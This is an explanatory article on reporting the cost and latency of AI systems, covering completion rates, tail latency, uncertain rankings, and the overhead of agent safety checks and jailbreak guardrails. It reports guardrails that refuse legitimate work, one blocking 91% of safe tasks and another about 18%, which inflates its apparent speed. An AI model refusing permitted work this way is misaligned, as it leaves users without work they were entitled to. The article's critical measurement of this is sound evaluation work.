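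Cost per completed task can also be misleading, because it leaves out the cost of finishing the incomplete tasks. If a person finishes each of those for $5, the average cost per task is about $2.27 with Qwen3.5 and 97 cents with Luna, although their cost per completed task is the same. Evaluators should therefore always publish the completion rate next to the cost per completed task, as the RADE framework recommends.

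### Slow tasks that the median hides

For three of the eleven systems, the 95th-percentile time was around 1,000 seconds, or roughly 17 minutes.

| System | Score | Median time | 95th-percentile time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 86.0 | 18 s | 240 s |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.7 | 31 s | 197 s |
| GLM-5.2 with GLM-5V-Turbo | 41.1 | 107 s | 607 s |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 73.7 | 116 s | 1,119 s |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.5 | 199 s | 990 s |
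| Qwen3.6-27B | 68.3 | 268 s | 1,046 s |

Muse Glimmer's median time is close to GLM's, but its slow tasks take almost twice as long. Its median is much lower than Qwen3.8's, but its 95th percentile is higher. Luna is off the frontier when systems are compared on median time, because Terra beats it on both score and time, but it joins the frontier when they are compared at the 95th percentile, where it is the fastest of all eleven systems.

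These times include queueing at the provider and work done by the test software, such as running database queries. The researchers sent one task at a time, so the results don't show how a system would perform with many users at once. The 95th percentile depends on only the six or seven slowest of the 128 tasks.

Stenstrom and colleagues decline to publish a strict ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol leads Claude Fable 5 by 0.97 points, but the 95% interval for the difference, calculated by repeatedly resampling the tasks, runs from −2.13 to 4.26. They ran each system only once, so they can't estimate how much its score would vary between runs. They treat the top nine systems as one group and consider only the last two clearly separate.

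The same caution should apply to the cost frontier, which includes both Sol and Terra. The full test cost $36.93 with Sol and $18.27 with Terra. Sol scored 2.4 points higher, but the interval for that difference also includes zero, so a buyer could pay about twice as much for an improvement that may not exist.

### What safety checks add

A check takes time to run and can also lengthen a task by making the agent try something else. Sah, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Verifier Tax*, with agents that use tools to complete airline and retail tasks. Their safety layer blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely. After a block, an agent using GPT-OSS-20B recovered 21% of the time on simpler tasks. On complex retail tasks, recovery was close to zero.

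The checks made conversations longer and used more computing without ensuring a safe result, which is the "tax" in the title. If 5% of attempts are completed safely, an operator pays for about 20 attempts per safe completion, and the extra turns add to that. Reporting only the delay per check would miss most of this cost.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, rates the certainty of this finding as very low because nobody has independently replicated it. The study's two models were also small (20 billion and 9 billion parameters), and stronger models may recover more often.

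*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* measures delay by dividing the average time per task with a guardrail by the average time without one. On safe household tasks, this ratio ranged from 0.96 to 4.45 when GPT-4o planned the agent's actions, and from 0.91 to 20.40 when DeepSeek-V3.2 did. RoboSafe, which uses a language model to check each action, had the highest ratio with both models.

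A latency ratio depends on the agent as well as the guardrail. A check that adds ten seconds doubles the time of a ten-second task but makes a two-second task six times as long. Evaluators should therefore also publish the delay in seconds. With GPT-4o as planner, RoboSafe's checks averaged 22.8 seconds per task, while Llama Guard's took less than one second.

The 0.91 ratio is for the version of Llama Guard that wrongly blocked about 18% of safe tasks, and the average includes those blocked tasks. If they took half their usual time and the rest took their usual time, the ratio would be 0.91. Half is plausible, because when the same version stopped an attack on the GPT-4o agent, the task took between 30% and 88% of its usual time. The whole apparent time saving could therefore come from refusing legitimate work. A separate ratio for tasks that ran to the end would show whether it does.

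The benchmark's leaderboard makes these ratios harder to compare by rescaling them so that the fastest guardrail scores 1 and the slowest scores 0. MADRA, in which several AI agents debate each request, had a ratio of 2.67 with GPT-4o and 4.70 with DeepSeek. Although MADRA slowed the agent more with DeepSeek, its speed score by this formula rises from 0.51 to 0.81, because RoboSafe's much higher ratio with DeepSeek widens the scale.

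### Checks that run after release

An operator can reduce waiting by releasing an answer before the check finishes. Suppose a model starts writing after 0.5 seconds and finishes after 4 seconds, and a check takes 0.7 seconds.

| When the check runs | User sees the first words after | Harmful text can stay visible for |
|---|---|---|
| On the request, before the model starts | 1.2 s | none, if the check catches it |
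| On the request, while the model starts | 0.7 s | none, if the check catches it |
| On the finished answer, before release | 4.7 s | none, if the check catches it |
| On the finished answer, after release | 0.5 s | 4.2 s |

The last option is the fastest, but a user can copy dangerous instructions in four seconds. If a system releases output before its check is complete, the evaluator should count anything harmful that reached the user as an unsafe release, even if the operator withdrew it later. Otherwise the system would get credit for both the speed of having no check and the safety of having one. The evaluator should also report how long the withdrawal took.

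Late checks can still be useful for prompting a review, as in Anthropic's monitoring of Claude conversations. But when a system also takes actions, a late check may find harm that nobody can reverse, such as the deletion of a file that had no backup. Other harm can sometimes be reversed, for example when a bank recalls a payment.

Checks that run before each action can also come too late. In the household tests, the agent had already carried out earlier actions by the time a guardrail of this kind stopped one. Even so, with GPT-4o as planner, RoboSafe reduced the share of attacks that caused harm from 47.7% to 5.8%, the lowest of any guardrail tested. Much of this protection came from stopping nearly everything, since RoboSafe also blocked 91% of safe tasks.

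### When two figures can share a chart

An evaluator first has to decide whether the chart compares models or services. For a comparison of models, the hardware and serving software should be the same. For a comparison of services, they can differ, because the customer is buying them along with the model. Hosted providers often don't disclose them anyway. In both cases, two systems should share a chart of cost or latency only if these conditions hold:

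- Both systems received the same requests, with the same mix of short and long ones.
- The clock started and stopped at the same points, and the evaluator treated network delay, queueing and safety checks in the same way.
- Traffic was similar, and each system's cost and latency came from the same way of running it.
- The costs use prices from the same date and follow the same rules for caching, retries and idle time.
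- The evaluator counted failed, refused and timed-out requests in the same way, and published the completion rate.
- Latency is at the same percentile, with enough requests to estimate it.
- The error rates came from the same version, host and settings as the cost and latency.

If a condition doesn't hold, the evaluator can sometimes fix the comparison. Readers can use token counts to recalculate costs at current prices, and latency measured across a range from light to heavy traffic is more informative than latency at a single traffic level. But nobody can calculate 99th percentile latency from an average, so the evaluator should run the test again or leave the system off the chart.
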